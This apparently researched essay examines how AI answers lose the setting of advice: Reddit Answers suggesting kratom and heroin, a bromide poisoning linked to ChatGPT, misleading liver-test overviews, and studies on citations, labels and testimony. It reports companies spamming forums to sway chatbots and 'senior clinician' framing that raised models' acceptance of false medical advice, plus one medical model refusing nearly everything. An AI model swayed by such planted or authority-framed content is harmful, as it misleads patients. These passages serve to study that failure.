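Unlike satirists and novelists, forum members and professionals usually mean the advice they write. Forum advice may still be wrong, and often only other members can tell. Professional advice is usually sound, but it depends on unstated conditions, such as the patient's weight, a monitor, protective gloves or a licence. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred information from institutions to information from private individuals. That preference doesn't solve either problem, because it can exclude a good forum post from an answer and doesn't supply the conditions that professional advice leaves out.

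### How members judge a post

A regular on a hobby forum can judge a post by much more than its text. The page shows how many people voted for it and who disagreed underneath, and a regular remembers which posters have been right before. Regulars also know the running jokes. On a cycling forum, the standard reply to any question about a creaking frame might be "Buy another bike", and it might well have the most votes in the thread. A newcomer would learn within a week that it's a joke, but a model that receives only the reply and its vote count could mistake it for the consensus.

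Replies matter most when a post is wrong. Doherty, who later became a moderator of Reddit's largest coronavirus forum, told Science News that early in the pandemic a user posted a weak preprint suggesting that someone could have made the virus in a laboratory from a strain of HIV. Doherty wrote a detailed comment explaining why the results meant nothing. Anyone who read down the thread could see the correction, but a retrieval system that splits the thread into chunks may return only the post.

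Outsiders can also fake these signs. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking community say companies selling peptides and hormone treatments have secretly spammed it so AI chatbots will pick up the posts. Long-standing members may notice when several new accounts praise the same shop. A chatbot that answers "several users recommend it" hides that pattern and makes advertising look like shared experience.

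### Reddit Answers

An AI tool can also put advice in a misleading setting, as Reddit's own tool, Reddit Answers, did in October 2025. A healthcare worker was using Reddit's r/FamilyMedicine community when the mobile app suggested "Related Answers" below a thread. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that one of them, "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom. Kratom is a herbal extract that some US states ban, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that it can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. The answer's title was also misleading, because kratom's main active compounds act on the same receptors as opioids.

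Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes the worker's complaint that the first post the answer cited urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom. The worker then asked the tool about medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to sources of help. Another linked to a post, quoted in Gamereactor's *Reddit's AI chatbot suggests users try heroin*, whose writer said that heroin "has saved my life in those instances". Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that the tool also gave potentially dangerous advice about fever in newborn babies, mixed with some correct steps. The correct steps may have made things worse, because a parent who recognised them would have had more reason to trust the rest.

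Anyone who read the original post could see that the person who praised heroin was describing their own pain. The same claim could look like a suggestion from doctors when it appeared below a thread about family medicine. The complaint also warned that people could easily mistake the answers for information the community endorsed. The moderators could not turn the feature off, so they put a notice at the top of the page asking every user to "disregard anything it says".

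In response, Reddit stopped showing Related Answers on sensitive topics below people's posts. This removed the false association with family doctors, but it changed only where the answers appeared. Reddit announced nothing about how the tool words them. Someone who asked Reddit Answers about chronic pain could still have received the kratom advice.

A safer answer could still have mentioned the posts. It could have said, "Some Reddit users say kratom helps their chronic pain, but the FDA warns that it can cause seizures and liver damage. Stopping a prescribed painkiller suddenly can be dangerous, so it's important to ask whoever prescribed it first." This answer cites the users only for their own experience of pain and takes the medical advice from other sources.

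### What forums know

Zhao, Yang and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving* that Reddit has become a hub for health information. Removing its posts from health answers would lose knowledge that no institution has written down. Forums are good at finding rare problems because they bring together people who would never meet otherwise. Owners of an old dishwasher may discover that a certain error code usually means a cracked hose clip, long after the manufacturer has stopped updating the manual. Patients can notice side effects in much the same way.

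Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities*, analysed 410,198 Reddit posts from May 2019 to June 2025 about two drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Of the 67,008 users who said they were taking one of the drugs, 43.5% described at least one side effect. The most common was nausea, which trials had already established. But users also mentioned irregular periods, chills and hot flushes, which trials and regulatory documents may not fully capture, according to Penn Engineering's *Penn Researchers Use AI to Surface Unreported GLP-1 Side Effects* (2026). University of Georgia's *The side effects no one reported* says that nearly 4% of the users who reported side effects, or roughly 1,100 people, described reproductive symptoms.

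These percentages are not rates of side effects, because people with a problem have more reason to post, the users reported their own medication, and losing a lot of weight can disrupt periods by itself. Lyle Ungar, one of the researchers, says in HealthDay's *Social Media Captures GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Side Effects* (2026) that trials generally identify the most dangerous side effects but can miss the symptoms that concern patients most. He also accepts that social media is "not necessarily representative". The posts are good evidence that other patients have noticed a symptom, but weak evidence that the drug causes it.

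An assistant can say that. If a user asks whether semaglutide affects periods, it could answer, "In online posts, some people taking it have reported irregular periods. Researchers want to study this further but haven't shown that the drug is the cause. I'd suggest telling your doctor, and taking a pregnancy test if you could be pregnant." The user needs to know that the information came from patients' posts, because a trial result would justify a firmer answer. The dishwasher tip needs much less caution, since the owner can switch the machine off and look at the clip.

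### Conditions that professionals leave out

The claim that heroin relieves severe pain is true in a hospital. British doctors prescribe it as diamorphine. They know its purity and choose the dose, and a nurse watches the patient's breathing. The same treatment can kill without these safeguards.

Sometimes the missing condition is the advice's purpose. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe treating a 60-year-old man who came to a Seattle emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. To remove chloride from his diet, he had for three months replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. His blood contained more than 200 times the normal upper limit of bromide, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

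The man said that he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation, but they think that the statement was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". Some hot-tub disinfectants contain sodium bromide, and someone treating a hot tub could follow such advice safely. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. That note applies to almost any advice, whereas "Don't eat it" would have been just as short and would have supplied the missing condition.

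Journalists can drop a hedge as easily as a language model can. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that a chatbot suggested a man replace sodium chloride with sodium bromide, although his doctors wrote that they would never know for certain what it had told him.

The normal range for a blood test depends on the patient. In January 2026 a Guardian investigation, republished in Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, found that AI Overviews gave many numbers for the normal range of liver tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* adds medication and existing illnesses to the list. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said that the numbers might not be the right ones for the reader's test, and that people with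 serious liver disease can have normal results. Leaving out this second point was probably the most dangerous omission, because a reader whose numbers all fell within the range would see no reason to go back to the doctor.

Google removed the overviews for two of the searches, but slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced them. It left up other overviews that the Guardian had criticised, about cancer and mental health, and said they linked to well-known, reputable sources. A reputable link would not have fixed the liver answer, because the numbers could be correct for the laboratory that published them and still mislead the reader. Two sentences would have helped more, one telling readers to compare their results with the range on their own report, because ranges differ between laboratories and patients, and one telling them to keep any follow-up appointment,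 because normal results don't rule out liver disease.

The charity, now called Liver UK, signed an open letter in November 2026 asking the British government to set safety standards for AI-generated health information. Liver UK (2026) complains that AI answers can include information from other countries that is wrong for the UK, and that they don't always make clear where it came from. The country matters partly because units differ. British laboratories report bilirubin, a substance measured in liver tests, in micromoles per litre, while American ones use milligrams per decilitre, so a range from the wrong country can make a healthy result look alarming.

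Clinicians also get answers meant for the wrong patients, but they are better placed to notice. One radiologist told Moss and colleagues that Gemini was sometimes "way off", giving him paediatric answers about a middle-aged man and suggesting diseases of the uterus for an adult male patient. When he corrected it, he often got a more reasonable list of possible diagnoses, which he then looked up in specialist tools. He was the only clinician in the study to describe this problem, so his account doesn't show how common it is, and it's unclear whether he had mentioned the patient's age and sex at the start. A man would know that a disease of the uterus was a mistake, but few patients know which tumours occur mainly in children.

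### False advice in a professional tone

Models could catch some of these problems if they read professional text critically. In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether they do. The study covered 20 models and about 3.4 million prompts, according to *Large language models and misinformation*, a commentary from The Lancet, but Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives the figures as nine models and more than a million prompts.

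In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, Omar and colleagues tested models on three sets of text. For the first, two doctors added one false recommendation to each of a number of real discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. For the second, doctors selected 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 forum posts. For the third, doctors wrote 300 short clinical scenarios. The basic prompt asked the model to identify any medical information that was incorrect or made up.

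Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with this prompt, the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only about 8.9% of the false claims from Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives an overall figure of roughly 32%. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that what matters for these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

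That comparison alone can't support Klang's conclusion, because the claims differed as well as the style. False recommendations in the discharge notes included drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus and avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests. Both sound like ordinary advice. The forum claims included one about putting garlic in the rectum, which a model could reject regardless of how it was phrased. The clinical scenarios also fit his explanation poorly, since doctors wrote those too, yet the models seldom accepted the false information in them.

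Better evidence comes from prompts that kept the claim the same and added an argument for it. When the prompt said that a senior clinician had confirmed the claim, the models accepted more false advice in both the discharge notes and the scenarios, but it made little difference to the forum claims. When the prompt said instead that many people supported the claim, the models accepted only about one in eight claims, compared with nearly one in three under the basic prompt.

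The results may understate the problem in ordinary use, because the prompt told the models to look for errors, and a patient who asks what a discharge note means gives no such warning. But small models account for much of the problem. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, from 2024, had the best overall result and accepted 10.6%. Current leading models are much stronger, but the study can't show how well they would do. Models specially trained on medical text did worse than the general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

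A discharge note is still good evidence that a qualified person was involved. But that person was writing about one patient, and a recommendation that was correct for that patient may be wrong for someone else. The models in this study often checked such recommendations less than they would have checked a stranger's post about cold milk. When a model recognises the style of a discharge note, it should check the recommendation against other medical sources and consider whether the reader resembles the patient.

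### One instruction for three readers

A hospital doctor told Moss and colleagues how a team uses professional advice. A senior doctor asks a trainee whether a patient with chronic kidney disease can start Entresto, a heart failure drug, and the trainee doesn't know. While the others discuss the patient's nutrition, the interviewed doctor looks this up in Open Evidence, a search tool that answers from medical papers. About 30 seconds later, the interviewed doctor reports that it should be fine to start, but that they should wait for that day's echo, a heart ultrasound.

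Suppose an assistant retrieves only the sentence "It is fine to start Entresto in a patient with chronic kidney disease." The team could act on it because they had the patient's records and were waiting for the scan. The table lists conditions the sentence leaves out, most of them from the drug's standard prescribing information, and compares what a ward nurse and a patient at home can do about each.

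| Hidden condition | Nurse on the ward | Patient at home |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has heart failure of a kind that the drug treats | Can look up the diagnosis and the scan | Knows only what a doctor has explained |
| A qualified person has prescribed it | Can check the prescription | Knows whether they have one |
| The patient has taken no ACE inhibitor, such as ramipril, for 36 hours | Can check the drug chart and ask | Can check the packets, given the names |
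| The patient has never had angioedema, a sudden swelling of the face or throat | Can check the records and ask | Usually knows |
| The patient is not pregnant | Can ask or arrange a test | Can take a test |
| The dose suits the patient's kidneys | Can compare it with the latest results | Cannot judge |
| Someone will recheck blood pressure, potassium and kidney function | Can arrange it | Needs an appointment |

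A nurse meets most of these conditions or can quickly check whether they are met. The assistant could write: "Chronic kidney disease doesn't rule out Entresto. Before the first dose, check that the patient has had no ACE inhibitor in the past 36 hours, has never had angioedema and isn't pregnant. Check blood pressure and potassium, and ask the prescriber to confirm the dose against the latest kidney results. If the echo isn't back, ask whether to wait for it."

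A patient can check fewer of them and needs different words: "Many people with kidney disease can take Entresto, but only take it if a doctor has prescribed it for you. Don't take it within 36 hours of a tablet whose name ends in '-pril', such as ramipril. Together they can make your throat swell until you can't breathe. Tell your doctor if your face or throat has ever swollen suddenly, or if you could be pregnant. You will need blood tests after you start."

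The patient's version leaves the kidney results to the doctor and replaces "ACE inhibitor" with something to look for on a packet. Clinicians already ask for changes like these. The doctor who described the ward round asks AI tools to write patient instructions at a fifth- or eighth-grade reading level, but wants technical language in summaries for other doctors. A pharmacist in the same study asks for explanations a fifth grader could read. Without such a request, an answer may be too hard for patients even when its sources are good. *Readability and Citation Sources of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Lymphoma-Related Health Questions* found that most of the answers it examined had references, mainly to government and institutional sources, but that the text was often far above the sixth-grade level that guidelines recommend for patients.

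The assistant often doesn't know who is asking. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* points out that patients often use these tools without formal training or an established way to check the answers. An answer for an unknown reader should therefore be safe for a patient. The assistant could say: "Some people with chronic kidney disease can take Entresto, at a dose that depends on how well their kidneys work. It needs a prescription and follow-up blood tests, and taking it within 36 hours of an ACE inhibitor such as ramipril is dangerous. Has a doctor prescribed it for you, or are you asking about someone in your care?"

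The question comes last because many people will never answer it but still need the warning. Moss and colleagues similarly suggest that systems ask when they are unsure of a user's circumstances. When the Seattle doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it neither gave a warning nor asked a question.

A false claim to be a nurse does little harm if it changes only the vocabulary and detail of the answer, since the nurse's version still contains the warning about ACE inhibitors. It would do more harm if it changed what the assistant accepted as true. In an example prompt from Omar and colleagues' study, quoted by Reuters, the user says, "I'm a senior clinician and I endorse this recommendation as valid." Prompts in that tone made the models more likely to agree with false advice.

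## What readers do with citations and source labels

The suggested answers about kratom and Entresto can protect readers only if readers notice the wording and act on it. An assistant can signal a setting with a link to the page, a category label such as "Satire", or a phrase in the sentence, such as "some Reddit users say". Research on AI answers has mostly tested links. The evidence on labels and memory comes mainly from studies of news headlines, printed articles and short stories, so it may not fully apply to AI answers.

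### Citations and trust

Citations make people trust AI answers slightly more, even when the citations are poor. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the text of Google's AI Overviews for nine searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One randomly chosen group saw references and another saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

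In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The result shows that people overlook a single bad link, but the study did not test whether they would accept a list of only bad links.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested that more severe case. Each of their 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, all the citations were random web addresses taken from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

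In a regression that separated valid citations from random ones, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The 0.13 gain is small enough to be due to chance, though Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust. When participants checked random citations by hovering over them to see the address, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. However, they checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Seeing a random address didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

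Studies of which AI answers people prefer give mixed results on citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes from people who compared answers from AI systems with web search. Irrelevant citations helped an answer win almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a model of the votes. *SciArena* (2025) found that users of a similar platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that SciArena's human judges even preferred answers with fewer citations, provided that the citations were varied. People who know a field may be better at spotting unnecessary citations. The votes in these studies show which answers people liked, but not whether they believed them.

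### Sources and wrong answers

More trust does little harm if sources also help people catch mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 US adults, who each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with or without three links, and with or without a paragraph of explanation. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

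| Theta's response | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. People who saw both links and an explanation still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers. This matters because chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked.

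When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a link.

The links in this experiment led to real, mostly accurate pages, so anyone who opened one could find evidence against a wrong answer. Advice taken out of its original context is harder to check this way, because the source page usually agrees with the answer. For example, the overview's link about eating rocks could help only readers who recognised the page as satire.

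### How often people open the links

Outside experiments, people open these links even less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and in 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

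PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reported that Google called the method flawed and said the searches didn't represent its traffic. One weakness is that Pew reran the March searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may have originally seen a different page. Pew also counted only the first three links in each summary. Questions that produce summaries may need fewer clicks anyway, but Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that the differences remained after they accounted for query length and form and each person's habits.

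A newer experiment, described by its researchers in ProMarket, avoids most of these problems. They recruited more than 1,000 people in early 2026 and used a browser extension to remove AI Overviews for a random group of them. When an overview appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. This confirms that overviews keep people from visiting other sites, but it doesn't provide a newer figure to replace the 1% for links inside them. UCLA Anderson Review reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website, but that figure includes searches without summaries.

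People click few citations even when asked to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, yet the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but the pattern fits the larger studies.

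Not clicking is often reasonable, since someone who wants the boiling point of ethanol has no reason to visit a chemistry site. But if a link is the only sign that advice came from a comedian, at Pew's rate readers will click it in about one visit in a hundred. Chapekis and colleagues note that overviews on phones may show no sources until someone taps "Show more", so some readers may not even see the link.

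### Satire labels and missing labels

A category label lets readers know what kind of page they are reading about without clicking on it. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods*, Garrett and Poulsen (2019) compared three labels on inaccurate political posts in online experiments with 218 and 610 people. The labels marked a post as disputed by fact-checkers, disputed by other users, or from a publisher that described itself as a humour site. The humour label reduced both belief in the post and willingness to share it. Garrett and Poulsen found no evidence that the other two labels helped.

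People also reacted less negatively to the humour label, possibly because they learned what the writer meant from "this publisher writes humour" but took "fact-checkers dispute this" as a sign that they had been wrong to believe the claim. If so, describing where a claim came from can be more persuasive than calling it false. The experiment used Facebook posts about politics, where people may resent fact-checkers. Someone asking an assistant about pizza sauce has less reason to be offended when simply told that a claim is false.

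Labels can also affect the items that don't have them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines, some with warnings. The two experiments involved more than 6,700 US residents, according to MIT News. In the experiment on sharing, people who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Among people who saw warnings on some false headlines, the figure was 16.1% for the headlines with warnings and 36.2% for the false headlines without them. People seem to have assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines and found them true.

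This assumption can be logical. Suppose a reader thinks that a share j of surprising tips are jokes, and that an assistant labels a share c of the jokes and never labels a serious tip. The probability that an unlabelled tip is serious is then:

P(serious | no label) = (1 − j) / [(1 − j) + j(1 − c)]

If j is 0.20 and c is 0.75, this comes to 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%. Before the assistant used labels, the reader would have put it at 80%. Unlabelled tips are more likely to be serious, so the reader is right to trust them more on average. But the reader also gives that extra trust to the jokes the assistant missed.

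Pennycook and colleagues removed the problem by marking some true headlines as verified, so that people no longer took a missing warning as a sign of approval. Not every experiment with warning labels has found this effect. It might also be weaker in AI answers, because people usually read one answer at a time, while Pennycook's participants saw marked and unmarked headlines together. But someone who uses an assistant every day could learn to expect a label whenever advice comes from a joke.

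### What readers remember later

A reader may use advice weeks after seeing it, when the link and label are no longer in view. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay argue that people usually infer where a memory came from, using features such as how vivid it is and what they recall about the time and place, rather than retrieving a stored label. Someone who reads that a Reddit user once joked about adding glue to make cheese stick may later remember only that glue makes cheese stick. AI answers could make such mistakes more common, because they present advice from a joke and advice from a guideline in the same layout and tone. No study seems to have tested this directly.

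A related problem is the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For example, an article on atomic submarines was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students had retained some of what they read but stopped connecting it with its source.

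Later researchers often failed to reproduce the effect. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988), in *The Sleeper Effect Is Dead*, found that it appeared reliably only under certain conditions. In particular, readers had to pay attention to the arguments first and learn afterwards that they shouldn't trust the message.

People also pick up false beliefs from stories they know are fiction. In *Learning Facts from Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had students read short stories that made claims about the world, some of them false, and then take a general knowledge test. Students who had read a false claim were more likely to give it as an answer, and many thought they had known it before the experiment. They treated a claim made in a story as true of the world, which is a mistake on Lewis's account of fiction.

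These students knew they were reading stories, so a "fiction" label would have given them no new information. If an assistant mentions the ship's cook who treats a burn with water and goose fat, it should therefore say which part of the treatment works. "In a novel, a cook uses goose fat" identifies the source but leaves the reader to decide whether the fat is a good idea.

*Medium of mass misinformation*, a thesis from the University of Waikato, found that people rated both real and satirical headlines as more true after seeing them repeatedly. An assistant that mentions a joke to dismiss it also repeats it, which may make the joke seem more true.

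Repeating a false claim can be useful when the correction comes with it. In two experiments, Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim (*Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*) found that reminding people of a false headline before they read the correction improved their memory and the accuracy of their beliefs. This supports mentioning the satirical column to a user who has already read it.

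### Before, within or after the advice

General warnings before a text seem to do little to stop readers from picking up its errors. In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories might contain errors, and the students still picked up just as many. They picked up fewer, though still some, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, which made them attend to each claim. A notice above every chat that "AI can make mistakes" is also a general warning, so it probably won't help a reader spot which sentence came from a joke.

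Evidence conflicts on whether warnings work after a claim. The sleeper effect suggests that they come too late, because the reader has already absorbed the message. But Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues found the opposite for headlines in *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News* (2021). They had 2,683 people read headlines with no tags, or with "true" and "false" tags that appeared before, alongside or after each one. A week later, tags after the headline had reduced misjudgements by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags alongside and 5.7% for tags before. They suggest that a late tag works like feedback on a guess, and that people tend to remember such feedback.

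The materials may explain part of the conflict. The sleeper studies used messages with several arguments, which can stay convincing after a reader forgets the warning, while a headline makes a single claim. The headline experiment was also designed so that everyone saw the tag. A user who has found the dose, the recipe or the advice to put butter on a burn may stop reading and act on it before reaching a warning at the end.

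Studies of AI summaries also suggest that what people read first matters, though these studies varied the position of the summary, not of a warning. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated topics. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but position made no such difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. In *First Impressions* (2026), a shopping experiment with 278 people, AI summaries had more influence when people read them before customer reviews than after. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, so they may not have realised how much the summaries affected them.

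For a short piece of advice, it is probably safest to state the setting in the same sentence as the advice. "If your tap water has no chlorine, you can top up the tank straight from the tap" gives the reader the condition before the instruction. A reader who copies the sentence into a message to a friend also copies the condition, whereas a banner or footnote would be left out. This is partly a practical judgement, since none of these experiments compared such a sentence with a separate warning.

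### Links, labels and phrases compared

The closest experiment on phrases in AI answers tested expressions of doubt, not source labels. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. So a few words can change what people do with an answer, but similar phrases may not work equally well.

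Li and Aral tested highlighting statements within the text, in green when a search found similar content elsewhere and in orange when it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. On average, highlighted answers scored 0.16 points lower for trust than plain ones, and answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. Li and Aral say that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no group saw only green, so the orange may have caused the whole drop. They also measured trust rather than accuracy, and readers may be right to trust a statement less when other sources contradict it.

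| Signal | Evidence from AI answers | Evidence from news and print |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Raises trust slightly; helps people reject wrong answers when the page is accurate; people rarely open it | Not compared here |
| Category label | No test of a satire label found; orange highlighting lowers trust | A humour label reduces belief and sharing; warnings can make unmarked items more credible |
| Phrase in the sentence | "I'm not sure, but" reduces agreement and improves accuracy; no test of a phrase about the source found | A distrusted source's name makes an article less persuasive at first, but the effect can fade within weeks |

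A phrase about the source has a clear advantage over a link because everyone who reads the advice also sees the phrase. It could still fail if readers don't know what it implies. Only people who have heard of The Onion will recognize "according to The Onion" as a warning, while "according to a satirical newspaper" also works for everyone else.

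## The case for telling readers the setting, and the objections

A phrase such as "according to a satirical newspaper" reaches every reader, but it also takes up space and attention, so an assistant needs a reason to include it. The argument for telling readers the setting has four premises:

- Whether advice applies to someone depends on its setting.
- The reader of an AI answer usually can't see that setting.
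- The assistant often can.
- Telling the reader can improve a decision at little cost.

Critics of signalling usually deny one of these premises, and each premise does fail for some advice. Suppose a beekeeper in New Zealand asks, "What should I feed my bees in September?" The search returns a post from a British beekeeping forum, where a member wrote, "Give them thick syrup in September, two parts sugar to one part water." Thick syrup helps bees build up stores for the winter. But September is spring in New Zealand, when beekeepers who feed syrup usually make it thinner. The forum's members don't mention the hemisphere because they all live in the same one.

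### Why the origin of advice matters

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we trust testimony because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. He therefore thought we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they claim, or speak too hesitantly or too forcefully. An AI answer can hide nearly all of these signs. The reader can't tell that a health tip came from someone who sells the supplement it recommends, and the model replaces a hesitant or overexcited tone with its own.

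Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that children become more careful only after someone has deceived them. C. A. J. Coady defended a similar view in *Testimony* (1992). He pointed out that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny share of the reports they rely on. Most of the experience that Hume thought justified trust in testimony is itself testimony, which makes his account circular.

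The setting matters on both Hume's view and Reid's. Hume thinks a reader who knows nothing about a source has little reason to believe it. Reid thinks the reader may believe it until a reason for doubt appears, but an answer that hides the setting also hides any reasons for doubt that the setting would reveal.

Coady also defined testimony, and his definition helps explain what goes wrong when advice is repeated in a new setting. Speakers who testify offer their statement as evidence, have the competence or authority to make it, and address people who need evidence on the question. The Onion never offered its article about eating rocks as evidence. The British beekeeper meets all three conditions when addressing other British beekeepers, but may know nothing about hives in New Zealand and wasn't writing for anyone there.

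The obvious objection is that advice should be judged by its content alone. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Cool water, for example, helps a burn whether a nurse or a character in a novel recommends it.

A claim's source can matter little once someone has checked the claim independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before its source is known. A careful publisher prints such claims nine times as often when they are true as when they are false, so its name raises the probability to 90%. A joke site prints true and false claims equally often, so its name leaves the probability at 50%. The assistant then finds independent evidence that is 99 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. This raises the probability to 99.9% for the publisher's claim and 99.0% for the joke site's. The source made a difference of 40 percentage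 points before the check and less than one point after it.

But an assistant often can't check the advice. When a regular visitor to an island writes that the ferry office closes for lunch, the main reason to believe it is that the writer has been there. Advice is also often incomplete without its setting. "Give them thick syrup in September" is good advice in one hemisphere and poor advice in the other, so nobody can judge it without knowing where the writer keeps bees.

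### What the reader can't see

Jennifer Lackey describes an extreme version of the reader's position in *Learning from Words* (2008). A man called Sam sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It looks like a diary in English, and he reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the author's people. The statement is true and the diary is reliable. But Lackey argues that Sam isn't justified in believing it, because he knows nothing about how these aliens write, and what looks like a diary to him might be their science fiction.

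People who use an assistant are better off than Sam, because they know what kinds of text humans write and have probably found earlier answers to be right. They can use that experience to judge how reliable the assistant is on average, but if one sentence in an answer comes from a comedy column, they may be no better able than Sam to recognise it.

Lackey also argues that people learn from a speaker's words, whatever the speaker believes. In one of her examples, a teacher who rejects the theory of evolution teaches it accurately from good textbooks, and the pupils gain knowledge from the lessons. If Lackey is right, the case for signalling depends on whether a language model's statements are reliable and whether readers have reasons to rely on them, not on whether the model believes or understands anything.

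Goffman's essay "Footing", reprinted in *Forms of Talk* (1981), divides the speaker into three roles to describe who is responsible for a statement. The animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter wrote for a minister, the secretary is the animator, the speechwriter is the author and the minister is the principal.

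The glue comment on Reddit had an author but no principal, since the commenter didn't mean it. When the overview restated it without naming anybody, Google appeared to be the principal, and many people reacted as if Google had recommended glue. A hospital stands behind its pain-relief protocol only when its own trained staff use it. Rewriting can therefore make advice seem to have a principal when it had none, or make a limited commitment seem general.

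Chirag Shah and Emily M. Bender argued more broadly for visible sources in *Situating Search* (2022). They were responding to a proposal by Google researchers to replace lists of search results with a model that would answer like an expert. Shah and Bender argued that people search for many reasons, and that a single answer serves only some of them. Someone who compares sources can verify a claim, learn which kinds of site to trust, and find useful things they weren't looking for.

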